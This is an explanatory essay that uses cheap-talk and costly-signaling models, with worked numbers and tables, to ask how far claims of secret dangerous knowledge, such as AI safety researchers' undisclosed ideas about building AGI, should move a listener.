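# Claims of Secret Dangerous Knowledge: Cheap Talk or Credible Signal?

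## What it means to claim a secret too dangerous to share

A hazard claim is any statement that amounts to "I know something dangerous that I cannot share." People who work on weapons, disease or computer security sometimes have good reason to make one. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could do great harm and how to prevent it, make hazard claims about ideas for building more powerful systems. A hazard claim takes almost no effort to make and can earn the speaker respect or help win an argument, so a listener has to ask whether it is evidence of anything. Signaling theory, which economists and biologists use to study when messages and acts reveal something hidden about their sender, offers a way to answer.

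A clear example comes from a written conversation between Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk from AI (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). They discussed how much computation it would take to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. Yudkowsky objected to an estimation method that he associated with a recent publication by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. As he summarized it, the method assumes a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on an analogy with the human brain, and 10¹³ training steps, based on past trends in training. Each step uses 10¹⁶ operations, for a total of 10²⁹. Yudkowsky said he thought the method was wrong because he had "specific ideas about how you get AGI" by some route other than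 enlarging existing networks, but he did not say what those ideas were.

He described his reason as a dilemma: saying a true theory of how to build AGI aloud does the world a disservice, and an argument that rests on a false one is unsound. Either way, he could not share the theory. This left Ngo with the same problem as every listener to a hazard claim, which is that the speaker's reason for silence also prevents anyone from checking the claim.

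Yudkowsky did try a way around this. He suggested that learning the specifics of how AGI works, whatever they turned out to be, would probably move a person away from the brain analogy. If that were so, Ngo would not need to hear the secret. A rational person's present confidence in a hypothesis H equals the average of the confidence levels they expect to have after learning the details e, weighted by how likely each detail is:

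P(H) = Σ P(e) × P(H | e)

If every possible detail would lower the average, the present figure is already too high and should come down now. The inference is valid, but Ngo would have to accept that the details would all lower the average, and he had reason not to. He said he had once found the rapid rise of humans a fairly compelling reason to expect a rapid rise of AI. After looking into how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, he attributed part of the leap to a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat, and he moved away from Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky answered that other factors would favor AI, such as the ease of running more of it. The two could therefore argue about the general rule, with examples on both sides, but Ngo could say nothing about the specific ideas.

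### What counts as an information hazard

The usual name for such knowledge, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." For example, according to a script by Liu and Writer for the video channel Rational Animations, somebody anonymously published online a simpler method of making fentanyl, a drug many times stronger than morphine, in the 1990s. Illegal laboratories then used the method to make much more of the drug, which contributed to the present overdose crisis. The term also covers knowledge that harms only the person who has it, such as the spoiled ending of a novel. Hazard claims concern harm to other people, and Yudkowsky coined the word "exfohazard"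 for that narrower class.

Bostrom deliberately limited the definition to true information, leaving aside the harm that false information does. A mistaken recipe for a superweapon is therefore not an information hazard, even if it frightens its author. Anyone who calls an untested idea an information hazard is claiming that the idea is correct as well as dangerous.

The definition also covers general ideas. Bostrom separated data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to create the danger. For a well-prepared developer, the idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb may be all the guidance required, and showing that a bomb is possible makes imitation more likely. A claim to hold a dangerous secret can therefore reveal useful information. A researcher who announces that a cheaper route to AGI exists, but is too dangerous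 to describe, has told rivals that there is something to look for. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. Liu and Writer give the example of the Smyth report, the American government's 1945 general account of how the Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb. The second public edition omitted a few sentences from the first about fission products that hinder further fission and had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. Soviet researchers noticed the omission and concluded that the effect was important.

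Revealing that a dangerous secret exists can itself give others a hint, so anyone who takes the hazard seriously has some reason not to mention it at all. People who speak up can still be sincere, since a warning may do more good than the hint does harm. But the people who guard dangerous knowledge most carefully may never tell anyone they have it.

### Belief, substance and quality

A listener who asks whether to believe a hazard claim may be asking whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker has a specific idea that they could write down and hand to a trusted colleague, or whether that idea is correct, new and dangerous. People confuse these questions, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

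If a researcher resigns from a well-paid post because she will not help publish her team's work, her resignation is good evidence that she means what she says. It is weaker evidence that she has a specific idea, because a person can be deeply convinced that a line of research leads to something terrible without knowing any of the particular steps. It hardly bears on whether the idea, if she has one, would work. If she also leaves a written description in a sealed envelope with a notary, that shows a text existed on a certain date, but the text may be nonsense.

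An honest speaker with a specific idea can still be wrong about its quality. The idea may not work, it may work but have been in print for years, or it may be new and correct but make too little difference for anyone to do harm with it. Yudkowsky allowed for error in his own case. He thought that winning the argument by giving specifics would be bad for the world only if the specifics were correct.

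Rumors about AI companies and cryptography show that a speaker can be much surer that a secret exists than of what it is. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was almost sure, based on several sources he trusted, that one or both companies were holding back a major discovery. He had heard that it might be a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA, a widely used encryption system. But he was far less certain about what the companies had found, and he warned against drawing conclusions before seeing results. Neither company had confirmed anything, and no public evidence showed that RSA was broken. Aaronson's near-certainty therefore applies to the existence of a discovery, not to the factoring algorithm. There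 is no need to doubt his sincerity, but he was passing on what others had told him, so his claim is only as reliable as his sources.

### What a speaker gains

Two rewards await a person who makes a hazard claim, and neither depends on its being true.

Claiming to have a secret can bring status. The German sociologist Georg Simmel described how in his 1906 essay "The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies." He thought that many people are fully satisfied by owning something only when others must do without it. Because valuable things tend to belong to the few, people suppose that whatever the many may not have must be valuable. This mistake makes a secret seem valuable whatever its content. Listeners also imagine something grander than the published fact would have been. Simmel's simplest case is a child who boasts of knowing something the others don't, which raises the child's standing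 even when there is no secret.

In Simmel's account, the owner of a secret gains status because other people know they are shut out. Someone who also hides the secret's existence gains none. The status comes from announcing a secret, which a speaker with nothing to hide can do as easily as anyone else. Claiming that the knowledge is *dangerous* makes the speaker appear responsible as well as clever. Some AI safety researchers complain that colleagues respond to this incentive.

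Simmel argued from observation and offered no measurements. Marx and Muschert, in *Simmel on secrecy*, treat his essay as a source of "sensitizing principles" on which later researchers might build, and they judge its influence to have been diffuse at best. The essay describes a motive well but doesn't show how common it is. Concern for reputation can also work against the motive. Bostrom observed that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking flaky. A hazard claim may lower the speaker's standing among skeptical colleagues, but it probably raises it among people who already fear the hazard.

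The other reward is an advantage in advocacy. A campaigner for a law, a grant or a halt to some research program normally has to present reasons, which opponents can search for weaknesses. A secret reason can support a public conclusion without facing that scrutiny, as Yudkowsky's undisclosed ideas supported his public rejection of the compute estimate. Opponents who doubt the secret seem reckless, and those who demand to see it seem even more so. Yudkowsky did not press this advantage as far as he could have, because he stated the difficulty himself and went on to offer arguments that Ngo could answer. A less scrupulous advocate may have a stronger effect on the audience by doing neither.

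### How far the statement should move a listener

Here, a *holder* is a speaker who has the dangerous knowledge, and a *pretender* is one who claims to have it but doesn't, whether lying or honestly mistaken. The claim's strength as evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a holder would make the claim divided by the probability that someone without the knowledge would. Bayes' rule multiplies the listener's prior odds, the odds before hearing the claim that the speaker has the knowledge, by this ratio.

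Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a researcher has dangerous knowledge. The researcher then claims to have a secret too dangerous to share. If people with such knowledge make this claim 80% of the time and people without it make the claim 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 19, and the listener's belief rises to about 9.5%. If people without the knowledge make the claim only 2% of the time, the ratio is 40, the odds become 40 to 19, and the same claim raises the listener's belief to about 68%. For the listener to think the secret is as likely as not, the ratio must reach 19, which means that people without the knowledge make the claim only about 4% of the time.

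The difference between 9.5% and 68% mostly reflects how many people are sincerely mistaken, rather than how many lie. Suppose that forty of a hundred researchers have a specific idea they sincerely think is dangerous. Each idea has an even chance of being correct, each correct idea an even chance of being new, and each correct and new idea an even chance of being dangerous. Five researchers are then holders, which gives the 5% prior. Thirty-five are sincere but mistaken, and sixty have no such idea. Being mistaken feels the same as being right, so suppose both holders and mistaken researchers make the claim 80% of the time. Four holders and twenty-eight mistaken researchers then make it. If ten of the other sixty bluff, thirty-eight of the 95 non-holders make a false claim, which is the 40% rate in the first calculation.

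If no one bluffed, the listener's belief would rise only from 9.5% to 12.5%, or four speakers in 32. Raising it to 68% would also require keeping nearly all the people with bad ideas from speaking, which a test of character cannot do.

The ratio can also fall below 1. If only 20% of real holders ever mention having a secret, while 40% of everyone else claims to have one, a listener who hears the claim should lower their belief that it is true from 5% to about 2.6%. It is hard to measure how discreet holders are, because those who never mention their secret go unnoticed.

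Repeated reports help less than they seem to, because outsiders rarely know whether they share a source. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger, said he had heard accounts similar to Aaronson's. If two such reports came from separate sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios would multiply to 4 and a 5% prior would rise to about 17%. If both came from the same employee, the second would add nothing, and belief would stay at 9.5%.

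All of these rates are assumptions, and speakers choose whether to speak. Economists use models of *cheap talk* to work out the rates from what holders and pretenders each stand to gain. Cheap talk is a message that is free to send, binds nobody and gives the listener no way to verify it.

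## Theory: what a free claim can tell the listener

To find those rates, game theorists look for an *equilibrium*. In equilibrium, no speaker could do better by sending a different message, and the listener responds as well as she can given her beliefs, which she forms by applying Bayes' rule to how speakers behave. What a hazard claim can reveal in equilibrium depends on whether the speaker wants status or action.

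### A speaker who wants deference

Suppose that people with dangerous knowledge (holders) and people without it (pretenders) both want deference, and that the listener defers more to a speaker she thinks is more likely to be a holder. Before the speaker says anything, she puts that chance at 5%. The claim tells her the most when every holder makes it and no pretender does. Hearing it then raises her belief to 100%, and silence lowers it to zero. But a pretender can get the same deference by saying one sentence, so pretenders start making the claim too. Once a tenth of them make it, her belief on hearing it falls to about 34%. Once half of them do, it falls to 9.5%. Silence still lowers her belief to zero, so the remaining pretenders also have reason to make the claim. When everyone makes it, hearing it leaves her belief at 5%.

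The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If one message sent in equilibrium brought more deference than another, everyone sending the other would switch, because switching is free and every speaker wants deference. Every message in use must therefore bring the same deference. Since deference rises with belief, every message must also leave the listener with the same belief. Her beliefs after the various messages have to average out to the 5% she held beforehand, so each of them is 5%. Economists call this a *pooling equilibrium*, because holders and pretenders act alike and the listener can't tell them apart. Stronger wording doesn't help, because if "so dangerous I haven't told my own family" brought more deference than the plain claim, everybody would say that.

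People with real secrets also lose when listeners ignore free claims. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco, a company that thinks the two equally likely. Sally gets 2 units of benefit from the demanding job, whatever her ability. The undemanding job gives her 1 unit if her ability is low and nothing if it is high. Rayco gets 1 unit from giving her the demanding job if her ability is high, 3 from giving her the undemanding job if it is low, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally would claim high ability either way, so Rayco ignores her claim. The demanding job is then worth 0.5 units to Rayco on average and the undemanding job 1.5, so it always chooses the undemanding one. If Sally's ability is high, she gets nothing, even though both sides would gain if Rayco could believe her. A researcher with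 a real secret is in the same position when others can profit by inventing one.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study every case of this kind, where the speaker's preferences about the listener's response don't depend on the truth and the listener knows it. They show that such a speaker can gain from free talk only if there is some way of informing the listener in which every message leaves the speaker better off than no information would. A status seeker can't meet this condition because the listener's beliefs must average out to the starting 5%. If one message raises the listener's belief, another must lower it, and a speaker who sends that one does no better than before.

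The result also covers listeners whose response changes only at certain levels of belief. Suppose a listener ignores anyone she thinks is less than 50% likely to have a secret. A claim could then raise her belief from 5% to 9%, because speakers gain nothing from that increase, so pretenders have no reason to copy the claim. But the claim still wouldn't change what she does.

Speakers with known motives can sometimes say something useful, though. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would recommend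 reform 2 every time, so he can't always follow it.

In equilibrium, the think tank always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two-thirds of the time and reform 2 the other third. A recommendation of reform 1 is therefore always right, so the lawmaker passes it and the think tank gets a payoff of 1. A recommendation of reform 2 is right exactly 75% of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing it and not. He passes it half the time, which also gives the think tank 1 on average. Since the two payoffs are equal, the think tank has no reason to deviate. Lipnowski and Ravid describe the think tank as gaining credibility "by degrading self-serving information." The equilibrium is delicate because the lawmaker has no reason to pass reform 2 exactly half the time.

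Something similar can happen with a campaigner who is known to prefer a ban on some research to an audit, and an audit to nothing. Regulators can believe her when she says her secret calls only for an audit, but should discount her when she says it calls for a ban. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) likewise finds that an expert with transparent motives can credibly compare one dimension of a problem with another. If a researcher would be equally pleased to be famous for a warning about pathogens or about software, listeners can believe her when she says which worries her more. The paper adds that some such experts do better to stay silent, roughly those who prefer a balanced response to a lopsided one, since any comparison tilts the response.

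These examples depend on the speaker liking two messages about equally well. A hazard claim gives her no such choice, because the alternative to "I have a dangerous secret" is "I don't," and nobody defers to her for saying that. If listeners already accept that a status seeker knows of a danger, she may therefore be able to tell them where it lies, but she can't persuade them that she knows of one.

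### A speaker who wants action

What an advocate wants usually depends partly on the truth. Someone who has found a grave danger wants a stronger response than someone who has found a small one, even if both want more than the listener would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of cheap talk, which analyzes speakers of this kind.

In the simplest model, the speaker knows how severe the danger is, a number t that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. She sends a free message, and the listener then chooses how strongly to respond, a number a on the same scale. The listener wants the response to match the severity, so his loss is (a − t)². The speaker wants him to overreact by an amount b, so her loss is (a − t − b)². The listener knows b but not t.

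The speaker can't credibly report the exact severity. If the listener took the reported figure at face value, a speaker with b = 0.1 who knew that the severity was 0.4 would report 0.5. Subtracting a standard allowance for exaggeration doesn't fix this because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, if the listener subtracts an amount c, the speaker can add b + c. But they also explain that talk can still be useful if the listener only ever draws one of a few conclusions. The speaker may then find that the only possible exaggerations are too large to be worth making.

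Suppose the speaker has only two messages, "mild" for a severity below some cutoff and "grave" for anything above it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works out where the cutoff has to be. The listener responds to each message with the middle of the range it covers, which is t₁/2 for "mild" and (t₁ + 1)/2 for "grave," where t₁ is the cutoff. A speaker whose severity is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the messages, or speakers just to one side of it would switch. Her ideal response, t₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

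t₁ + b = ½ × [t₁/2 + (t₁ + 1)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener responds with 0.15 to "mild" and 0.65 to "grave." A speaker who knows that the severity is 0.25 wants a response of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she calls the danger mild, although she wishes the listener would do more about it. A speaker who knows that the severity is 0.35 wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she calls the danger grave.

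More messages are possible if the speaker is less biased. The indifference condition has to hold at every cutoff, and a little algebra shows that each range must then be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale from 0 to 1 when

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The width w has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the speaker can use at most two. For b = 0.05, it is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the speaker can use at most three. When b is 0.25 or more, two messages are no longer possible. Every speaker then sends the same message, and the listener responds with 0.5, as she would have without hearing anything.

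| Speaker's bias b | Severities each message covers | Listener's responses | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.133; 0.133 to 0.467; 0.467 to 1 | 0.067; 0.3; 0.733 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 | 0.15; 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Free talk is therefore still quite useful when the speaker's bias is small. With b = 0.1, the listener's average loss is 63% lower than it would be with no information, and with b = 0.05 it is 81% lower. Most of what she learns comes from the milder messages, because the most alarming one always covers the widest range, so a speaker inclined to raise alarms is most informative when saying there is little to worry about.

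These are the best outcomes available, but the listener may not reach them. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call "babbling," in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, might as well say anything. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is implausible when the two people share a language and an interest in using it. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

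#### When most speakers have nothing

Assuming a uniform spread of severities is generous to hazard claims, since most people have no dangerous secret. Suppose instead that 95% of speakers have no secret, and so a severity of zero, while the severities of the other 5% are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With b = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which only speakers with a severity above about 0.2 make the claim, and the listener responds to it with about 0.6. A speaker with no secret would like a response of 0.1, which is much closer to zero than to 0.6, so she doesn't make the claim. In this equilibrium, the claim proves that the speaker has a secret, even though the listener initially put the chance at 5%.

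The equilibrium fails when b exceeds 0.25. If only holders made the claim, the listener would respond with about 0.5. Speakers with nothing would prefer that to no response, so they would make the claim too. Whether a listener can trust an advocate's secret reason therefore depends mostly on how the advocate would behave without one. Someone who would drop the matter if she had found nothing is believable. A campaigner who wants a research program stopped regardless of what she has found is much like the status seeker, whose preferred response also doesn't depend on the truth.

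The calculation assumes that the listener knows how biased the speaker is. Suppose, in the original version with evenly spread severities, that the listener thinks b is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. She still responds to the two messages with 0.15 and 0.65, but the speaker calls any severity above 0.2 grave. The severities behind the two messages average 0.1 and 0.6, so the listener overreacts by 0.05 to either one. The calculation also assumes that the speaker knows the severity, which a sincerely mistaken researcher does not.

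### Shared interests and a distaste for lying

Free talk works best when the speaker would be worse off if the listener believed something false. Farrell and Rabin show this by changing Sally's preferences so that an able Sally finds the undemanding job boring and a less able Sally finds the demanding job stressful. Each then wants the job that suits her, so she tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her without a diploma or other costly proof. Farrell and Rabin call each type of Sally "self-signaling" because she wants Rayco to believe she has a given ability only if she has it.

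The same hazard claim can therefore be credible in one setting and not in another. Suppose a biologist tells her lab partner, "Don't run that experiment. I can't tell you why." If the experiment is harmless, the warning wastes her time as well as his, and she has no audience to impress, so he has good reason to listen. If she says the same thing on a conference stage, she loses nothing if the claim is false, and it may make her seem more interesting.

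Another of their examples is closer to a hazard claim because a person profits from keeping her knowledge to herself. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and it gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and it loses 2. If it hires her as a manager and lets her choose the task, each gets 3. Without her information, Rayco expects only 1.5 from picking a task itself, so it would rather make her a manager. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her, but this requires Rayco to treat any refusal to answer as evidence for one task over the other. Farrell and Rabin find that absurd, because if Sally said she refused to tell, Rayco would understand her, and she would gain by becoming a manager.

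Refusing to share can thus preserve a bargaining advantage, and a speaker who cites a secret to ask for a say in policy is in a similar position to Sally. The important difference is that Rayco already knows Sally has the information, while someone who hears a hazard claim doesn't know whether the speaker has any.

A claim is not entirely free if lying is unpleasant or risky for the speaker. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) extends the model of the biased advocate with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty might come from an audit that sometimes exposes lies, the work of faking evidence, or a plain dislike of lying. Chung and Harbaugh found that most of their experimental subjects had a limited dislike of lying.

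In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every speaker exaggerates, but the listener can still work out exactly where speakers at the low end of the scale stand. Because she allows for exaggeration, she would underestimate the danger if a speaker told the plain truth. Speakers at the high end run out of room to exaggerate, so they bunch together on the strongest messages. A larger penalty for lying shrinks this group, but no finite penalty eliminates it. This is a problem for hazard claims, because "too dangerous to tell you" is already near the top of the scale.

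A simple calculation shows how much a distaste for lying might help. Suppose that everyone who holds dangerous knowledge claims to have it, that a claimant gets deference equal to the listener's belief in the claim, and that other people's distaste for lying is spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the same scale. Non-holders lie when the deference outweighs their distaste. In equilibrium, about 20% of them lie, and the claim raises the listener's belief from 5% to about 20%. If distaste ranged from 0 to 10 instead, only about 5% would lie, and the listener's belief would rise to about 51%. Making the distaste ten times as strong raises belief by much less than tenfold because a more credible claim brings more deference, which tempts more people to lie.

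This applies only to people who know they are lying. In the earlier group of a hundred researchers, thirty-five were sincere but mistaken. If they and the five holders all made the claim, and the other sixty weighed deference against costs of lying that range from 0 to 1, the listener's belief would reach only about 10.8%. If none of the sixty lied, it would rise to 12.5%.

### Reputation when the secret never comes out

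People usually decide whether to believe a speaker by looking at her record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This can be worthwhile even for a speaker with bad motives, because she can later use her credibility to deceive the listener. A good record therefore shows that a speaker has been accurate, but not whether she was honest or was building trust to exploit later.

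A speaker's record is less informative when even honest speakers make mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extend Sobel's model to market insiders and gurus who have imperfect private information about an asset's value. The public therefore can't easily tell a dishonest forecast from an honest mistake, so opportunists can mislead the market repeatedly "without ever being fully found out."

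For example, suppose an honest guru is right 70% of the time and a manipulator, who lies about half the time, is right 50% of the time. An investor starts out thinking she is equally likely to be following either one. If five of the next ten forecasts are right, the typical score for a manipulator, she should still think there is a 29% chance that the guru is honest. If honest gurus were never wrong, a single miss would prove that she was following a manipulator.

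In both models, the public eventually sees something to compare with what the speaker said. Ottaviani and Sorensen (2015) model professional experts whose only reward is an evaluator's opinion of their ability. The expert receives a signal, whose quality depends on her ability, and sends a message. The evaluator later observes what was true, compares it with the message, and updates his opinion of her.

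If the speaker never reveals her secret, the evaluator has nothing to check her claim against. A holder and a pretender then leave the same record, a claim followed by silence. The pretender can repeat the claim every year for twenty years without being proved wrong. The absence of a disaster does not count against her either, since she can say that her discretion prevented it. Aaronson's report about OpenAI and Anthropic is different because either company might publish its discovery, and readers could then see whether he had been right. But if Yudkowsky never describes his ideas about how to build AGI, no later event can show whether they would have worked.

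A speaker might still have earned a reputation elsewhere. A virologist with thirty years of sound, checkable work is less likely than a stranger to be inventing a hazard or to be confused about one, so a listener should give her a higher prior. But an opportunist can also gain more by exploiting such a reputation. She would lose it if she lied about something checkable and the truth came out, but she can keep it if she invents a hazard that nobody will ever check.

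Even a modest chance of exposure could deter her from bluffing. If a successful bluff would gain her 1 unit and exposure would lose her 5, she will bluff only when the chance of exposure is below one in six. For a secret that she alone knows and has never written down, that chance is close to zero.

### The holder who says nothing

Claiming to have a secret may give others a clue to it, so holders have a reason to stay silent that the discussion so far has left out. Bluffers lack this reason because they have no secret to give away, although a false claim might send others on a fruitless search.

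Worry about giving clues can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. In the same group of a hundred researchers, the claim raised the listener's belief from 5% to 9.5% when ten people bluffed and 80% of those with an idea spoke up. If worry reduces that rate to 20%, one holder and seven mistaken researchers make the claim alongside the ten bluffers, and her belief rises only to 5.6%. If the rate falls to 10%, the likelihood ratio drops to about 0.7, and the claim lowers her belief to 3.6%. Caution keeps both holders and mistaken researchers quiet, since both think they have something to protect, so most of the remaining claimants are bluffers.

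Concern about misuse may well silence people who have dangerous knowledge more than people who mistakenly believe they do. A researcher whose idea really works has probably thought harder about what others could do with it. Respected experts with such knowledge also have the most reason to be careful, because their hints are more likely to prompt others to look for it.

Silence, meanwhile, is hardly evidence of anything, since so many researchers are silent because they have nothing to say. With the rate at 10%, 86 of the 100 researchers say nothing, and on average 4.5 of them are holders, so the listener should think a silent researcher 5.2% likely to have dangerous knowledge.

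A ratio below 1 can't last if bluffers want only status and their listeners reason correctly, because the claim would then bring less deference than silence and bluffers would stop making it. So if the ratio is below 1 and the claims keep coming, the people making them must be getting something other than status, be sincerely mistaken, or be speaking to an audience that believes them more than it should. Advocates often have such audiences. A crowd that already fears a technology may reward the claim no matter how little others learn from it.

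A holder who weighs the good a warning might do against the harm of the clue it gives has interests closer to her listeners', and if they know she is doing this, they have more reason to believe her. But they can't see her reasoning any more than they can see the secret, and a pretender can describe the same painful choice.

### High stakes and a ratio of 1

The size of a claimed danger matters a great deal to what listeners should do, and they sometimes feel they should act on even a doubtful claim because the danger would be so great if it were real. But the size of the danger doesn't make an uninformative claim evidence that the danger is real.

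Suppose a funder thinks there is a 5% chance that a research program has a hidden danger that would cause $100 million in damage, and that stopping the program would cost $10 million. The expected damage is $5 million, so she lets it continue. A researcher then tells her about a secret danger too terrible to describe. If the claim's likelihood ratio is 1, her odds stay at 1 to 19 and she still lets the program continue. If the ratio is 3, her belief rises to about 13.6% and the expected damage to $13.6 million, so she stops it. If the possible damage were $1 billion, the expected damage would be $50 million even before the researcher spoke, and she should already have stopped the program.

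The researcher might instead say that the damage would be ten times what the funder thinks. If naming a larger figure is free and brings a stronger response, pretenders will name it too, so the funder should not change her estimate of the damage.

She might not have had an estimate because she had never considered that the program could be dangerous. The claim may then prompt her to look into it, and she may conclude that the chance is well above 5%. In that case the claim was useful, but any change in her belief should come from what she finds.

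## Theory: which costs separate real secrets from invented ones

When a speaker would make a hazard claim whether or not it was true, the listener has to look at what the speaker does. An action can be evidence of a secret if it is more costly for people who don't have one than for people who do. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out how much more costly it has to be. He asked how a diploma could persuade an employer to pay more even if the applicant had learned nothing useful while earning it.

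In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to everybody else. After paying for the required education, a less productive worker has 2 − y* left and a more productive one has 2 − y*/2, while either would have 1 without it. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education. At y* = 1.5, for example, it would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25. The employer's rule then sorts everyone correctly, although education hasn't made anybody more productive.

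Applied to hazard claims, Spence's condition is:

cost to a holder < worth of being believed < cost to a pretender

Suppose being believed is worth 10, and some act costs a holder 6 and a pretender 14. A holder who performs it gains 4 and a pretender would lose 4, so all holders and no pretenders perform it, and a listener who sees the act can be sure the secret is real. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*. The costs needn't be in money. Spence included time and "psychic" costs, so a pretender's discomfort at deceiving people counts toward the 14.

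An act that costs holders and pretenders the same amount can't separate them, however large the amount, because whatever makes it worthwhile for one makes it worthwhile for the other. Once an act costs enough to keep pretenders away, raising the cost doesn't make it better evidence. In Spence's example, raising y*, the education level employers take as proof of high productivity, from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the productive workers poorer and improves the sorting "not one bit." If being believed is worth 10, and acts always cost pretenders 14 for every 6 they cost holders, then an act that costs pretenders just over 10 costs holders only about 4.3, and a listener gains nothing by demanding more.

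Even when the ratio of costs is right, there may be no available act that separates holders from pretenders. Spence pointed out that signals sometimes come only in certain sizes. For example, a small gesture might cost holders 3 and pretenders 7, while a drastic one costs holders 12 and pretenders 28. If being believed is worth 10, both groups would make the small gesture and neither would make the drastic one. A researcher who can either sign an open letter or wreck her career is in roughly this position.

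The separation also depends on the size of the reward. If being fully believed is worth 20, some pretenders will perform the act that costs them 14. As more of them do, the listener becomes less sure that someone who performs it is a holder. If partial belief is worth a proportional share of the 20, pretenders stop joining in when her belief falls to 14/20, or 70%. The table again assumes that the listener initially believes 5% of people are holders.

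| Worth of being fully believed | Share of pretenders who act | Listener's belief on seeing the act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 100% |
| 20 | 2% | 70% |
| 50 | 14% | 28% |
| 100 | 32% | 14% |
| 280 or more | all | 5% |

The act becomes gradually less informative as the reward for being believed grows, but it still carries some information when that reward is several times the act's cost to a pretender.

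### Sincere mistakes

So far, "pretender" has meant a bluffer, but the word also covers people who are sincerely mistaken, whose costs differ from a bluffer's. A mistaken researcher thinks he has found something, so a sacrifice costs him 6, the same as it costs a holder.

This limits what any sacrifice can prove. In the earlier group of a hundred researchers, an act that rules out every bluffer still leaves five people with real secrets and thirty-five who sincerely but mistakenly believe they have one, so the listener's confidence that any one of them has a real secret can't exceed 12.5%.

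*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) describes two ways for a person to prove something about her own mind. One is a costly signal, which shows that she expects to gain more than she gives up. The other is a proof of knowledge, in which she does something that would be very hard without the knowledge, as in a well-designed exam. A sound proof of knowledge must always let a sincere person convince the examiner and almost never let a faker do so.

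A sacrifice is a costly signal, but it reveals only what the speaker expects. To learn more, someone has to examine the idea or something that only the idea makes possible. If a reader could reliably rule out incorrect ideas, twenty of the forty sincere researchers would remain, and the listener's belief would rise to 25%. If the reader also knew the literature well enough to recognize old ideas, ten would remain, and the listener's belief would rise to 50%. It would reach 100% only if the reader could judge the danger as well.

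### Giving up credit for a discovery

A researcher who keeps a real discovery secret gives up a publication, and perhaps a job or a prize with it. Claiming to have made this sacrifice doesn't prove that she has a discovery, because a bluffer can make the same claim without having a paper to give up. Suppose the lost credit is worth 6. The real holder loses 6 by withholding her paper, and the bluffer loses nothing. Spence's condition requires the bluffer to lose more than 10, so withholding publication doesn't separate real holders from bluffers.

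Withholding in fact costs a real holder more than a bluffer, because only the holder has something to publish. A holder who cares only about her own standing gets 6 by publishing. Claiming to have a secret is worth 10 times the listener's belief, so she will withhold only if listeners will be at least 60% sure of her. They won't be, because bluffers can claim freely. The only holders who still withhold the details are those who would have done so anyway for safety, and the rest publish and stop being claimants. When ten people in the group of a hundred bluffed, the claim raised belief to 9.5%. If half of those with an idea published it instead, belief would reach only about 7.7%.

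A good publication record makes a claim of secret knowledge slightly more credible. If a chemist who has published five papers a year for a decade suddenly publishes none, others can see that something has changed, but they can't tell whether the chemist is keeping a secret or has run out of ideas.

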